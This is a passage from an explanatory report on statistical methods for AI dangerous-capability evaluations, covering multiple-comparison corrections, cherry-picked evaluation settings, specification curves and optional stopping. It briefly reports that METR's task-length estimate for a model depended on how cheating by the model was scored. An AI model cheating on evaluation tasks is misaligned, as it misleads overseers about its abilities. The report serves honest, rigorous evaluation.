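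P(at least one false certification) ≤ m0 × α/m0 = α

The Bonferroni correction allows for all m capabilities being present, even after the evidence has ruled some out, while Holm's method corrects only for those not yet ruled out.

Holm's procedure is also a shortcut through a more general method called closed testing, in which an evaluator certifies that a capability is absent only after rejecting every combined null hypothesis that includes it, each at the 5% level. Six capabilities have 63 such combinations, and each capability belongs to 32 of them. Holm's procedure gives the same result as running Bonferroni tests on all 63, but it needs at most six comparisons. *A general approach to construct powerful tests for intersections of one-sided null-hypotheses* (2025) traces such shortcuts to a property called consonance, which means that whenever the procedure rejects a combined hypothesis,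 it also rejects at least one of its members. The paper's own test is more powerful in some settings but lacks this guarantee. An evaluator could use it to show that a model lacks at least one of two capabilities but not learn which one, and so get little help in choosing safeguards.

Holm can certify more absences than Bonferroni, but its extra certificates carry less information than Bonferroni's bounds. When Holm certifies an absence, the matching simultaneous interval usually shows only that the rate is below the threshold, without giving a tighter bound. According to Schultzberg, Spotify's platform supports only Bonferroni for this reason, and European drug regulators recommend Bonferroni intervals on similar grounds. A developer could reasonably use Holm to decide which absence claims to make and publish the Bonferroni bounds alongside them.

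Holm helps more when more of the null hypotheses are false. In Schultzberg's simulations and analysis of 1,296 Spotify experiments, Holm and a related method raised the share of changes launched by about 4 to 5 percentage points when the family contained only success measures. The gain was close to zero when few measures had really changed. In a test for the absence of a capability, the null hypothesis is false when the model lacks that capability, so Holm helps most with weak models and least with models that have most of the capabilities.

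### Simes and Hochberg

Simes's test uses all the p-values together. It rejects the combined null hypothesis that every capability is present if, for some i, the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/m. In the example, the third smallest p-value, 0.011, gives the most favourable comparison. Its adjusted value is 6 × 0.011/3 = 0.022, which is below 0.05, so the evaluator can conclude that the model lacks at least one of the six capabilities. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer a Simes correction alongside Bonferroni in their paper on absence claims.

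In 1988, Yosef Hochberg turned the idea into a procedure for individual claims. His procedure uses Holm's limits but starts from the largest p-value and works down. At the first p-value that is at or below its limit, the evaluator certifies the corresponding absence and every other one with a smaller p-value. In the example, 0.20 and 0.03 exceed their limits but 0.016 does not, so the evaluator certifies the same four absences as under Holm.

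Holm and Hochberg can give different results. If the p-value of 0.009 had been 0.0105, Holm would have stopped there and certified one absence, while Hochberg would still have certified four. Under Holm, a developer can therefore lose several certificates because of a single borderline result early in the sequence.

This leniency relies on an assumption about how the tests depend on one another. Simes's test keeps its error rate within α when the tests are independent, and under many kinds of positive dependence. In the worst case, its error rate can reach α × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), which is about 12% for six tests at the 5% level. Until recently, statisticians knew little about how the test behaves under milder negative dependence. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) presents its results on Simes's test as the first under one such condition, and cites only one other recent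 paper on negative dependence, which concerns Hochberg's procedure.

Negative dependence arises easily when evaluators compare models. If model B has a lucky run, its advantage over model A looks larger and model C's advantage over B looks smaller. Absence tests that use separate batches of attempts have independent chance errors, so Hochberg's procedure is safe for them. Holm is the better choice if evaluators are unsure about the dependence.

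### Using the correlation between tests

Results from the same people or test items are often correlated. Bonferroni and Holm don't account for this. Resampling methods estimate the correlation from the data and raise the p-value limits accordingly. For six normally distributed results with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the limit for the smallest p-value rises from 0.83% to about 1.1%.

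Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's 1993 method suits a trial that measures several outcomes for each participant. The analyst shuffles the labels that mark who had access to the model, but keeps each person's outcomes together. This preserves the correlation between outcomes and removes any effect of the model. The analyst then recalculates every p-value, records the smallest, and repeats the process thousands of times. The corrected p-value for the strongest observed result is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value was at least as small as that result's original p-value. For the remaining results, the analyst repeats the comparison with the stronger results removed, much as in Holm's procedure.

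Shuffling is valid only if the labels would be interchangeable without an effect. The method also requires that the joint distribution of any group of test results stay the same whether or not the other null hypotheses are true. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's step-down method (2005) avoids the second requirement. It usually uses the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the observed data, to estimate how large the biggest standardised difference would be by chance.

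These methods are of little use for the six absence tests. An absence test compares one model with a fixed threshold, so there are no labels to shuffle. If the attempts are independent, there is no correlation to exploit either. The bootstrap fails on a run with no successes because resampling 550 failures produces only failures, which misleadingly suggests that the success rate is known to be exactly zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found a corresponding fault in simulated pass-or-fail evaluations with 15 items, where 95% bootstrap confidence intervals contained the true rate only 69% of the time.

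### Tolerating a share of false certifications

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are wrong. For absence tests, this is the expected share of certificates that are false, counting a report without certificates as zero. The evaluator sorts the p-values, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most iα/m, and certifies that absence and all those with smaller p-values. In the example, the fifth-smallest p-value, 0.03, is below its limit of 0.0417, so the procedure certifies five absences, the same five the developer would have certified with no correction.

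Like Simes's test, the procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent in a suitable way. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version works under any dependence because it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.45 for six tests. In the example, no result is significant under this version, so it is stricter there than Bonferroni, even though it controls a more lenient error rate.

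Statisticians often use false discovery rates in genetics, where researchers screen thousands of genes and can retest the promising ones. Schultzberg argues that these rates are poorly suited to decisions where a single error has serious consequences, because a low average share of errors does little to help the team that acts on a wrong result. The argument is stronger for catastrophic risks. If a developer publishes twenty claims that dangerous capabilities are absent and the one about pandemic pathogens is false, the nineteen correct claims do not make up for it.

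Developers can also weaken Benjamini-Hochberg by adding easy tests. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold for five capabilities. If the developer tests only those five, independently, the procedure has a 5% chance of falsely certifying that at least one is absent. Now suppose the developer adds 95 tests for things the model plainly cannot do, all with p-values close to zero. The p-value limit for each of the original five rises to nearly 5%, and the chance of at least one false certification rises to about 22%. The false discovery rate falls to 0.25%, because nearly all the certifications are now correct. Adding these tests makes Bonferroni stricter. Holm is unaffected, because after certifying the 95 easy absences it tests the remaining five as though they were the whole family.

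The share of certificates that are wrong depends on how many of the tested capabilities the models have, as well as on the procedure. Schultzberg cites an analysis of nearly 5,000 effects in online experiments, which estimated that about 70% of the tested changes had no effect, and that 18% to 25% of significant results were false even when each experiment had only one measure. The same arithmetic applies to claims that a capability is absent. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of certifying a capability as absent when it is present at the threshold, and a 74% chance when it is absent. If models have 10% of the capabilities under test, about 0.7% of the certificates are false. If they have 70%, the share is 14%. Certificates from an unchanged test therefore become less reliable as models improve.

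Controlling the false discovery rate is better suited to exploration. In their study of how images affect refusals, Zhang and colleagues used Holm for seven families of tests and Benjamini-Hochberg for the other two. In one of those two, they tested which of ten image properties changed a model's behaviour, and in the other they compared thirty combinations of model and topic. A developer could use Benjamini-Hochberg to screen hundreds of tasks for signs of danger, since each flag leads only to further investigation.

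### The price in trials

A stricter level requires more evidence, but less than one might expect. For a test that allows no successes, Bonferroni requires (1 − p0)^n ≤ α/m, which gives

n ≥ [ln m + ln(1/α)] / [−ln(1 − p0)]

The number of trials each test needs grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. At a 1% threshold, each doubling of the family therefore adds about 69 trials to each test, whether the family grows from five tests to ten or from 500 to 1,000. The table shows the number of trials required for families of different sizes and the chance that a harmless model (true rate 0.1%) passes a given test.

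| Tests in family | Clean trials per test | Trials in total | Harmless model passes a given test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | 74% |
| 6 | 477 | 2,862 | 62% |
| 10 | 528 | 5,280 | 59% |
| 50 | 688 | 34,400 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 986 | 986,000 | 37% |

Because pass rates fall, the zero-success trial counts understate how much longer the correction makes each test. A single 473-trial test that allows one success has a 92% pass rate. To match that rate under Bonferroni, each of ten tests needs 924 trials with two successes allowed. This almost doubles the length of each test, while the zero-success counts suggest an increase of 77%. In uplift trials, correcting for fifty comparisons requires about 2.5 times as many participants as making a single comparison, at 80% power.

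Doubling the sample size to recover the power lost to a correction is feasible for automated tests. Once an evaluator has built the environment and can generate enough independent tasks, a few hundred more attempts only take more computing time. Doubling may not be feasible for trials with human participants or for tasks that an expert has to write by hand. In those cases, a smaller family of well-chosen tests makes more sense than a long list of underpowered ones.

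Schultzberg points out that Bonferroni is also the easiest correction to plan for, because the analyst only has to replace α with α/m in the usual formula. Planning for Benjamini-Hochberg requires guessing how many null hypotheses are true. A cautious evaluator using Holm can plan as if for Bonferroni and treat any additional certificates as a bonus.

Researchers often skip corrections because they reduce statistical power, but uncorrected results with p-values near 0.01 may not hold up as more data come in. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, studied how three small language models explained rare failures of a software tool. In an early analysis of 120 failures, models wrote shorter explanations when told directly about the failure (p = 0.0095). After Mao increased the total to 210 trials, the p-value was 0.109. A Bonferroni correction for six tests would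 have made the early result non-significant at the 0.05 level.

### How the procedures perform on AI evaluation data

Arawjo compared eleven strategies for handling p-values, including no correction, on data resembling small AI evaluations. The simulated evaluations produced pass-or-fail results, continuous scores or ratings from one to five, for between 3 and 20 models or prompts. Each simulation compared every pair, so 20 models required 190 tests. Because all the models answered the same items, their results were correlated. Sample sizes ranged from 15 to 1,000 items, and Arawjo ran each combination of settings 500 times. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results for three or five models.

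The familywise error rate was the share of repetitions with at least one false difference, with a target of 5%. Power was the probability of finding the truly best model significantly different from all the others. The table gives averages over all sample sizes for most of the strategies.

| Procedure | Pass/fail: error | Pass/fail: power | Continuous: error | Continuous: power | Real pass/fail: error | Real pass/fail: power |
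|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| Hochberg | 2.3% | 22.0% | 3.2% | 40.6% | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% | 3.8% | 14.4% |
| Friedman-Nemenyi | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.9% | 36.4% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
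| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% | 2.1% | 15.3% |

All of these procedures had average error rates below 5%, but the resampling methods exceeded that level in places. Westfall-Young reached 6.9% on simulated pass-or-fail data with 50 items, and Romano-Wolf reached 7.8% on real data with ten items. Benjamini-Hochberg had the most power, but its low error rate in the table does not rule out the padding problem, which appears only when some null hypotheses are true and others are false. Arawjo measured error in simulations with no true differences, where any rejection is false and the false discovery rate equals the familywise rate.

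The procedures designed to control the familywise error rate differ little in power, apart from the very cautious Friedman-Nemenyi test. Holm gained about one percentage point over Bonferroni, and Hochberg added at most another tenth of a point. Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for samples of 30 or more and Juliet Shaffer's procedure for smaller ones. The averages give little reason to prefer Romano-Wolf, since Shaffer's procedure matched its power on the simulated data and slightly exceeded it on the real data.

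Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using logical links between comparisons. In pairwise comparisons of three models, if A and B truly differ, C cannot equal both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true. After the first rejection, Shaffer's procedure can therefore test the next comparison at α, where Holm's would use α/2. When each null hypothesis is that a model lacks a different capability, there are no such links, because the model may lack any combination of them, and Shaffer's procedure reduces to Holm's.

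Arawjo also advises against Romano-Wolf when any group has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome, because the method's error rate can then rise too high. Most dangerous-capability tests that support an absence claim have few successes or none, so they fall below this threshold. Following Arawjo's advice therefore means using Holm for separate absence claims.

### Testing in a fixed order

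A developer can avoid dividing the 5% error rate among its tests by ranking the capabilities before testing. It tests the first at the full 5% level. If that test certifies absence, it tests the next at 5%, and so on until a test fails to certify absence. The developer then makes no claims about the remaining capabilities, however small their p-values.

The proof depends only on the test for the first capability in the ranking that the model really has. The developer cannot falsely certify any of the others without first certifying this one, which happens at most 5% of the time. The argument holds for any number of tests and any dependence between them.

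The outcome depends heavily on the ranking. In the worked example, if the capability with p = 0.20 comes last, the developer certifies the other five, one more than under Holm. If it comes third, the developer certifies two, and if it comes first, none. The developer must fix the order before seeing any results, because choosing it afterwards would amount to no correction.

Because the first failure ends the sequence, a chance failure on one noisy test also rules out certificates in all later domains. With ten of the 473-trial tests that allow one success, a model with a true success rate of 0.1% in every domain would receive an average of only 6.4 certificates out of ten.

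Fixed-order testing works best when the claims are nested. A developer might want to show that a model's success rate at one task is below 10%, then below 5%, then below 1%. Each claim implies the ones before it, so the order is obvious, and 299 trials with no successes support all three without a correction. For unrelated capabilities, testing the most dangerous first seems sensible because that claim matters most, but one unlucky success in that domain would leave the developer unable to make claims about any other.

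### Hierarchical models

All these procedures change how much evidence a claim requires, but not the estimated success rates. Hierarchical Bayesian models adjust the estimates themselves. They treat the success rates for different capabilities as draws from a common distribution, estimate that distribution from all the data, and pull each estimate towards the others. Estimates based on few trials move much further than those based on many.

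Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima argued in 2012 that hierarchical models usually make a separate correction for multiple comparisons unnecessary, because they shrink extreme results that arise by chance towards the average. The AI Security Institute has developed HiBayES, a framework for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluation data. These models suit such data because attempts belong to tasks and tasks belong to domains. An evaluator can estimate the variation at each level without assuming that every attempt is independent.

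Pooling can, however, hide a dangerous exception. In the worked example, one test had only 160 clean trials. An analyst who considered that test alone, treating all success rates as equally likely beforehand, would put the probability of a rate above 1% at about 20%. Suppose the analyst instead used results from the other capabilities to set a prior with a mean of 0.5% and as much weight as 100 trials (a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 99.5). After the same 160 clean trials, the probability of a rate above 1% would be about 2%, and an analyst with a 5% limit would certify that the capability is absent.

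That 2% is correct on average if the capabilities come from the assumed distribution. But if this capability is an exception with a true rate of exactly 1%, it still produces 160 clean trials 20% of the time, and the analyst would certify it each time. The analyst gets a low error rate for typical capabilities partly by accepting a high one for outliers, which are the cases a safety evaluation exists to find.

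An analyst can reduce the danger by choosing a distribution that allows for occasional large exceptions and by pooling only within a domain. A model trained heavily on biology, for instance, may be good at biology tasks even if it is poor at hacking. Neither measure helps much when the exceptional capability has been tested in only a few trials. Hierarchical models are useful for describing a model's abilities across many tasks, but before a developer drops a safeguard, the evidence about the capability it guards against should also be sufficient without data on other capabilities.

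## Choosing evaluations after seeing the results

Bonferroni, Holm and the other corrections depend on the number of tests in the family, so they work only if the developer counts every test it ran. Post-hoc selection, which means choosing which evaluation, setting or analysis to report after seeing results, makes that count wrong. Suppose a developer runs 30 independent tests on a model that is exactly at the threshold in each. It publishes the three tests with the smallest p-values and applies a Bonferroni correction for three, so each p-value has to be at most 1.67%. The probability that the report contains at least one false certification is then

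1 − (1 − 0.05/3)^30 ≈ 40%

Dividing the significance threshold by 30 would have kept the chance of any false positive below 5%. But a reader who sees three tests cannot work out the right divisor, because a report of three passed tests may read the same whether the developer ran three tests or 30. Sosa and Betancourt (2026) prove more generally in *Statistics in the Age of AI* that if two states of the world would produce exactly the same data, no amount of data or computing power can show which one is real.

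A sceptical reader can use the Bonferroni correction to work out how many tests a developer could have chosen from before a published result stopped being significant. The maximum is 0.05 divided by the p-value. With a 1% threshold, a run of 550 clean trials has a p-value of 0.004, so it remains significant if it was chosen from up to 12 tests. A run of 986 clean trials remains significant if chosen from 1,000 tests, while the minimum run of 299 is significant only if it was the only test. This calculation helps if the developer chose among valid tests of the model's full ability, but not if it chose the prompt or tools with which the model did worst.

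### Decisions that stay open after a first look

Evaluating one capability involves many decisions, and each can change the score. A developer can therefore have 30 results to choose from without running 30 separate tests.

The most obvious choice is the task set, since an evaluator can report results on one collection of hacking tasks and leave out another. The choice of prompt and tools can matter more, as GPT-4 Turbo's results with different scaffolding showed. Evaluators also choose how many attempts to allow per task. A model that solves a task on 5% of independent attempts has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten, and an evaluator could report either figure as the success rate. Training also produces saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the developer decides which of them to test.

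Other decisions concern how to treat the model's output. Graders differ in strictness, whether they are people, programs or other models. Excluding tasks can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model succeeds at 8 of 100 tasks and the threshold rate is 10%. The p-value is 0.32, so the evaluator cannot certify that the capability is absent. If the evaluator then decides that four of the successes exploited faults in the test environment and drops those tasks, the model has 4 successes in 96 and the p-value falls to 0.03. The exclusions may be justified, but the evaluator should have looked equally hard for faults that caused failures.

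The developer can also move the threshold. Three successes in 50 attempts establish a rate below 15% (p = 0.046) but not below 10% (p = 0.25). Almost any result will support an absence claim if the developer sets the threshold after seeing it.

With three options for each of these seven decisions, there are 3^7 = 2,187 versions of the same evaluation. Many would use overlapping data, so their results would agree more often than those of independent tests.

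### Selection without intent

An honest evaluator can introduce the same bias by checking some results more carefully than others. Suppose she tests a model with a true success rate of 10% on 100 tasks. If the score is below 10%, she accepts it. If it is 10% or more, she suspects a bug, makes a small fix that doesn't change the success rate, and reports the score from 100 new tasks. Both tests are sound, but if she repeated this procedure many times, her reported scores would average 8.8%.

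Bugs are common enough to make her suspicion reasonable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety, describes a program that read multiple-choice answers by looking for a single capital letter. In longer responses, it found the pronoun "I" and recorded that as the answer. This produced a 48-percentage-point gap between two software frameworks, which shrank to 15 points after a correction. In another case, a program left out the answer options, so no model could choose "unknown", and the frameworks seemed to make every model much more biased.

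Gringras found both errors by reading the responses next to their scores, and notes that each false result had a plausible explanation. An evaluator who expected such a result might never have checked the responses. If evaluators search for bugs only when a model appears dangerous, they will remove the errors that raise its score and leave those that lower it.

The bias can arise even if the evaluator runs only one analysis and sincerely reports that she tried nothing else. If different data would have led her to exclude different tasks, her error rate depends on all the analyses she might have run. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths in 2013.

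### How far the lowest score falls

Suppose a developer tests a model with a true success rate of 10% on ten independent sets of 100 tasks and reports only the lowest score. Each score varies around 10% with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The lowest of ten normally distributed values is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the reported score averages

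10% − 1.54 × 3% ≈ 5.4%

The normal distribution is an approximation here, and an exact calculation gives 5.7%. The table shows exact figures for different numbers of sets. The last column is for a threshold rate of 10%, where an absence test on 100 tasks can allow at most four successes.

| Sets tried | Average lowest score | Chance that at least one set wrongly certifies absence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
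| 2 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 11% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 21% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 38% |

Larger sets make the reported score more accurate but do not make false certification less likely. With 1,000 tasks in each of ten sets, the lowest score averages about 8.5%. But a smaller shortfall is also enough to certify absence, and the chance of false certification on each set rises to nearly the full 5% significance level. The chance of at least one false certification across the ten sets therefore rises to about 40%.

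Selection has less effect when the results are correlated. If every pair of the ten 100-task scores has a correlation of 0.5, the lowest score averages 6.7% under the normal approximation. This is closer to what happens when a developer reanalyses one set of responses in ten ways. If the developer publishes all ten independent sets, the bias disappears, and the pooled estimate averages 10% with a standard error of just under one percentage point.

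*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2017) argues that analysts who use the data to choose their tests should control the error rate among the tests they choose. In one example, researchers measure many effects and test only those whose estimates are at least one standard error from zero. The usual cutoff of 1.96 standard errors gives a 5% error rate for a test fixed in advance. But when the true effect is zero, about 16% of the selected tests come out significant at this cutoff. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 brings the rate back to 5%, but calculating the new cutoff requires knowing the rule the researchers used to choose their tests.

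Data splitting works without such knowledge. The analyst uses one part of the data to choose a test and an independent part to run it. A developer that picked the lowest-scoring of the ten sets and then ran 100 new tasks of the same kind would again get an average of 10%. Splitting leaves less data for each stage, but Fithian and colleagues show how to recover some of the lost power by using the information in the first part that did not affect the choice. For automated evaluations, running new tasks is often simpler.

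Splitting removes only the part of the bias that comes from chance. If the developer picked a set because its tasks were unusually hard, new tasks of the same kind will be just as hard, and the model will score low again.

### What a selected pass is worth

Selection also weakens the evidence that a passed test provides. Suppose a test passes models that lack a dangerous capability 90% of the time (its power) and models that have it 5% of the time (false certification). Without selection, a pass multiplies the odds that the capability is absent by 18 (0.90/0.05), so a reader who began with even odds would now put the probability of absence at about 95%.

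Suppose instead that the developer runs ten such tests independently and announces that the model passed if it passes at least one. A harmless model will almost certainly do so. A model with the capability will do so with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The announcement therefore multiplies the odds by only

1 / 0.40 ≈ 2.5

and the reader who began with even odds ends at 71%. With twenty tests, the multiplier is 1.6.

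The failures that the developer left out may matter far more than the pass. A harmless model fails each test only 10% of the time, so one pass and nine failures would be about 35 million times as likely if the model had the capability than if it were harmless. This figure assumes the tests are fully independent, which real ones seldom are, but the results would still clearly be evidence of the capability even if the tests were strongly correlated.

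Honest developers also pay for selection if readers cannot rule it out. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a developer ran one test or ran ten and announced any pass. An announced pass then multiplies the odds by

(0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 4.2

A developer that ran only one test has a reason to let outsiders verify which tests it ran, because otherwise its result loses most of its value as evidence.

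### Which way selection pushes

In the example with ten sets, the highest score averages 14.8%. Reporting it would overstate the model's ability by about as much as reporting the lowest score would understate it, but overstating ability is the cautious error when the claim is that the model lacks a capability.

Evaluators can try many forms of elicitation without raising the risk of false certification, as long as they use the highest score. If a developer certifies absence only when the highest-scoring of ten set-ups passes the test, all ten have to pass. Berger proved that this kind of joint claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The false certification rate stays at or below 5% provided at least one of the set-ups brings out the capability at the threshold rate.

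Requiring a model to pass in every set-up raises the chance of failing a harmless model. A model with a true success rate of 2% in every set-up passes one 100-task test 95% of the time, but passes all ten tests only 59% of the time if the tests use independent tasks. A developer can reduce this risk by using some tasks to find the strongest set-up and fresh tasks to measure it.

Reporting only the result from the weakest elicitation method understates what the model can do. This is worse than choosing tasks on which the model happened to score low, because the score accurately reflects performance under weak elicitation and will recur on new tasks if the method stays the same.

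When the null hypothesis is that a model adds no danger, a developer could choose to report only results that are not significant. A trial with 80% power misses a real effect 20% of the time. If the effect is real and a developer runs five such trials independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one misses it, and the developer could report only that trial.

In public rankings of general ability, developers have the opposite incentive, to report their highest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranked models by having people choose between two models' answers. A few developers could privately test several variants of a model and submit only their preferred variant's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the usual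 scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of direct comparisons.

The researchers also placed private variants on the real site and found that submitting several could raise the best score even when the models were identical or nearly identical. With identical models, the whole gain comes from chance, as with the highest of the ten task scores. The ranking method assumed an unbiased sample of results, which selective submission did not provide. A developer that submitted several variants to a danger evaluation and reported only the lowest score would make its model look safer without changing it.

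### Running all the reasonable analyses

An analyst can address selection by running the analysis with every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results. Statisticians call each combination a specification and the sorted set of results a specification curve. If the conclusion holds along the whole curve, readers need not worry that the analyst picked a favourable combination.

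Gringras used this method in a study of six leading models from early 2026. The models answered 2,617 test items directly and through three kinds of scaffolding, which gave 62,808 responses. The analysis used 60,112 of these, excluding 2,000 from the wrong version of Google's Gemini and 696 others. The items measured bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with users to please them. The study did not test dangerous capabilities, so its numbers don't apply to them, but evaluations of those capabilities involve similar analytic decisions.

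One scaffold let the model reason in steps and call simple tools. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. In a third, called map-reduce, the model split each question into parts, answered them separately and combined the answers. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). Each of the other two lowered it by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered in advance as practically equivalent to no effect.

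Gringras's plan listed 29 decisions that an analyst could make differently. Even with only two options each, they would allow more than 500 million specifications. The main specification curve varied three of these decisions (which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to treat unreadable answers) and had 18 specifications. A broader exploratory curve varied nine decisions for five of the models and had 384 specifications.

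The map-reduce effect was significant in all 18 specifications of the main curve, but the results for the scaffold with a critic were much less stable. The main analysis found a small decline in safety with this scaffold, while in 74.2% of the 384 exploratory specifications the scaffold significantly improved safety. The two analyses covered different sets of models, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, an analyst free to choose could have published a significant result in either direction.

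Single decisions also had large effects. When Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, step-by-step scaffolding lowered Gemini's score on the multiple-choice tests by 1.6 points. Leaving those answers out turned the decline into a gain of 0.6 points. Replacing the model that judged refusals with a simple keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. An earlier version of the paper had used such a search, contrary to the registered plan.

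The choice of model mattered most. On the sycophancy items, the map-reduce scaffold lowered the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8 points. Results from either model alone would have seemed clear but misled readers about the scaffold's effect.

An effect that is stable across a specification curve can still be interpreted in different ways. Map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the copies of the model working on the parts got open-ended questions. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended form changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on several benchmarks, partly because the two forms needed different graders. Much of the consistent decline under map-reduce may therefore reflect the test's format more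 than the model's behaviour in use.

The 74.2% share of significant specifications is not the probability that the effect is real, because all the specifications use the same responses. An analyst could also raise or lower the share by adding near-copies of one specification. For a claim that a capability is absent, the least reassuring defensible specification is more informative than the share. If even that specification supports the claim, the developer cannot have produced the result by choosing among the listed analyses, although the list may omit a choice that matters.

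The choice of scoring rule can determine whether a model crosses a danger threshold. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take people. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating by the model. If the danger threshold were 40 hours, the model would be below it under one scoring rule and above it under the other two. Someone who chose the rule after seeing these estimates could therefore choose whether the model crossed the threshold.

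### An inspector with fresh data

All these methods depend on the developer to disclose or run the alternatives. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) proposed a check that requires neither. They considered a researcher who claims that a new algorithm beats an old one and reports only the datasets on which the new one did best.

They proved that requiring more datasets can make false claims easier. Suppose the new algorithm is no better than the old one, and the researcher always reports the best third of the results. The reported results will show an average advantage of about 1.1 standard deviations, however many datasets there are. But the average needed for significance at the 5% level is 1.645/√n, where n is the number of reported datasets, so it falls from 0.95 standard deviations for three datasets to 0.52 for ten.

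Komiyama and Maehara also considered a stricter p-value that treats the reported datasets as the best ones from a larger pool. It controls the error rate, but the reader has to know the size of the pool, and the test becomes so demanding that it misses many real improvements. Their preferred solution leaves the researcher's p-value nearly unchanged and adds an inspector, who tests the algorithm on additional datasets drawn at random. The inspector then compares the two averages:

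Z = (published average − inspector's average) / √(1/n + 1/k)

Here k is the number of datasets the inspector uses, and the results are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. A large Z suggests that the researcher picked favourable datasets.

One experiment compared two standard classification methods, logistic regression and gradient boosting, on 66 real datasets. Gradient boosting was better on average. By reporting only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression, a researcher could claim the opposite with a p-value of about 0.0026. An inspector who drew five datasets at random detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials.

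An outside tester could inspect a developer's absence claim in the same way, but selection would often be harder to detect. Suppose a developer publishes a set on which a model succeeded at 5 of 100 tasks, but the model's true success rate is 10%. Using a standard one-sided test of two proportions at the 5% level, a tester who runs 100 new tasks has only about a 30% chance of finding a significant difference. With 1,000 new tasks, the chance is still just under half, because the published set is too small for a precise comparison. The tester would do better to use the 1,000 tasks for a separate absence test, which does not depend on the developer's selection.

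The mathematical guarantee holds only if the published claim exceeds a minimum improvement, because an inspector cannot reliably detect selection that produces only a tiny advantage. The results also have to be normally distributed, and success counts near zero are not. Most importantly, the inspector's datasets have to come from the same distribution as the researcher's. In the experiment, both drew from the same 66 datasets, but nobody has a comparable list of all the tasks that might reveal an ability to make a biological weapon. If the inspector's tasks are easier than the developer's, an honest report will look cherry-picked, and if they are harder, the inspector may miss real cherry-picking.

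The inspector also has to vary whatever the developer might have selected. Testing on new tasks can reveal that the developer chose a favourable task set, but if the inspector uses the developer's prompt, tools, grader and checkpoint, the two results will agree even when the developer chose the weakest elicitation. The inspector therefore needs enough access to the model to try stronger elicitation. The check also comes after publication. This delay does little harm when the check corrects published results about an algorithm, but a developer may already have released a dangerous model by the time the inspector finishes.

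## Interim looks and repeated testing of successive models

An evaluator can also get a favourable result by choosing when to stop. Suppose she tests for a capability with a threshold rate of 1% and checks the p-value as the trials come in. If the model has no successes after 299 trials, she certifies that the capability is absent. Otherwise she continues to 473 trials, where the test allows one success, and then to 628, 773 and 913, where it allows two, three and four. Each test alone wrongly certifies a model at the threshold at most 5% of the time. But because she stops at the first pass, such a model has an 11.8% chance of being certified.

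Statisticians call this optional stopping. In 1969, Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated the standard figures for how often a two-sided 5% test of normal data gives a false positive when researchers repeat it at equally spaced points. According to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, the rate is 14.2% for five looks, 37.4% for 100 and 53% for 1,000. Five independent tests would give 23%, but the rate rises more slowly here because each look includes the earlier data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that the false positive rate can still reach 100% with unlimited data. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) found that Bayesian clinical trials also lose control of false positives, in much the same way, if they can stop early for success without an adjustment.

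*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes this account. It argues that an error rate belongs to the inference a researcher reports, so someone who planned five looks but stopped after three should correct for three. This rule is poor protection for a decision about safeguards. An evaluator following it would test at 5% on the first look, 2.5% on the second and 1.67% on the third. The first look alone can carry a 5% chance of a Type I error, and every later look adds to that chance.

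### Deadlines and clean runs

*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a paper on testing how models read financial charts, lists budget limits, a provider withdrawing its model, and interim results as reasons to stop an evaluation early. A budget or deadline set in advance does not inflate the error rate if it is unrelated to the results, but extending the deadline only when the model looks dangerous does. A fixed deadline can also bias the score if successful attempts take longer than failed ones, because counting only finished attempts leaves out too many successes.

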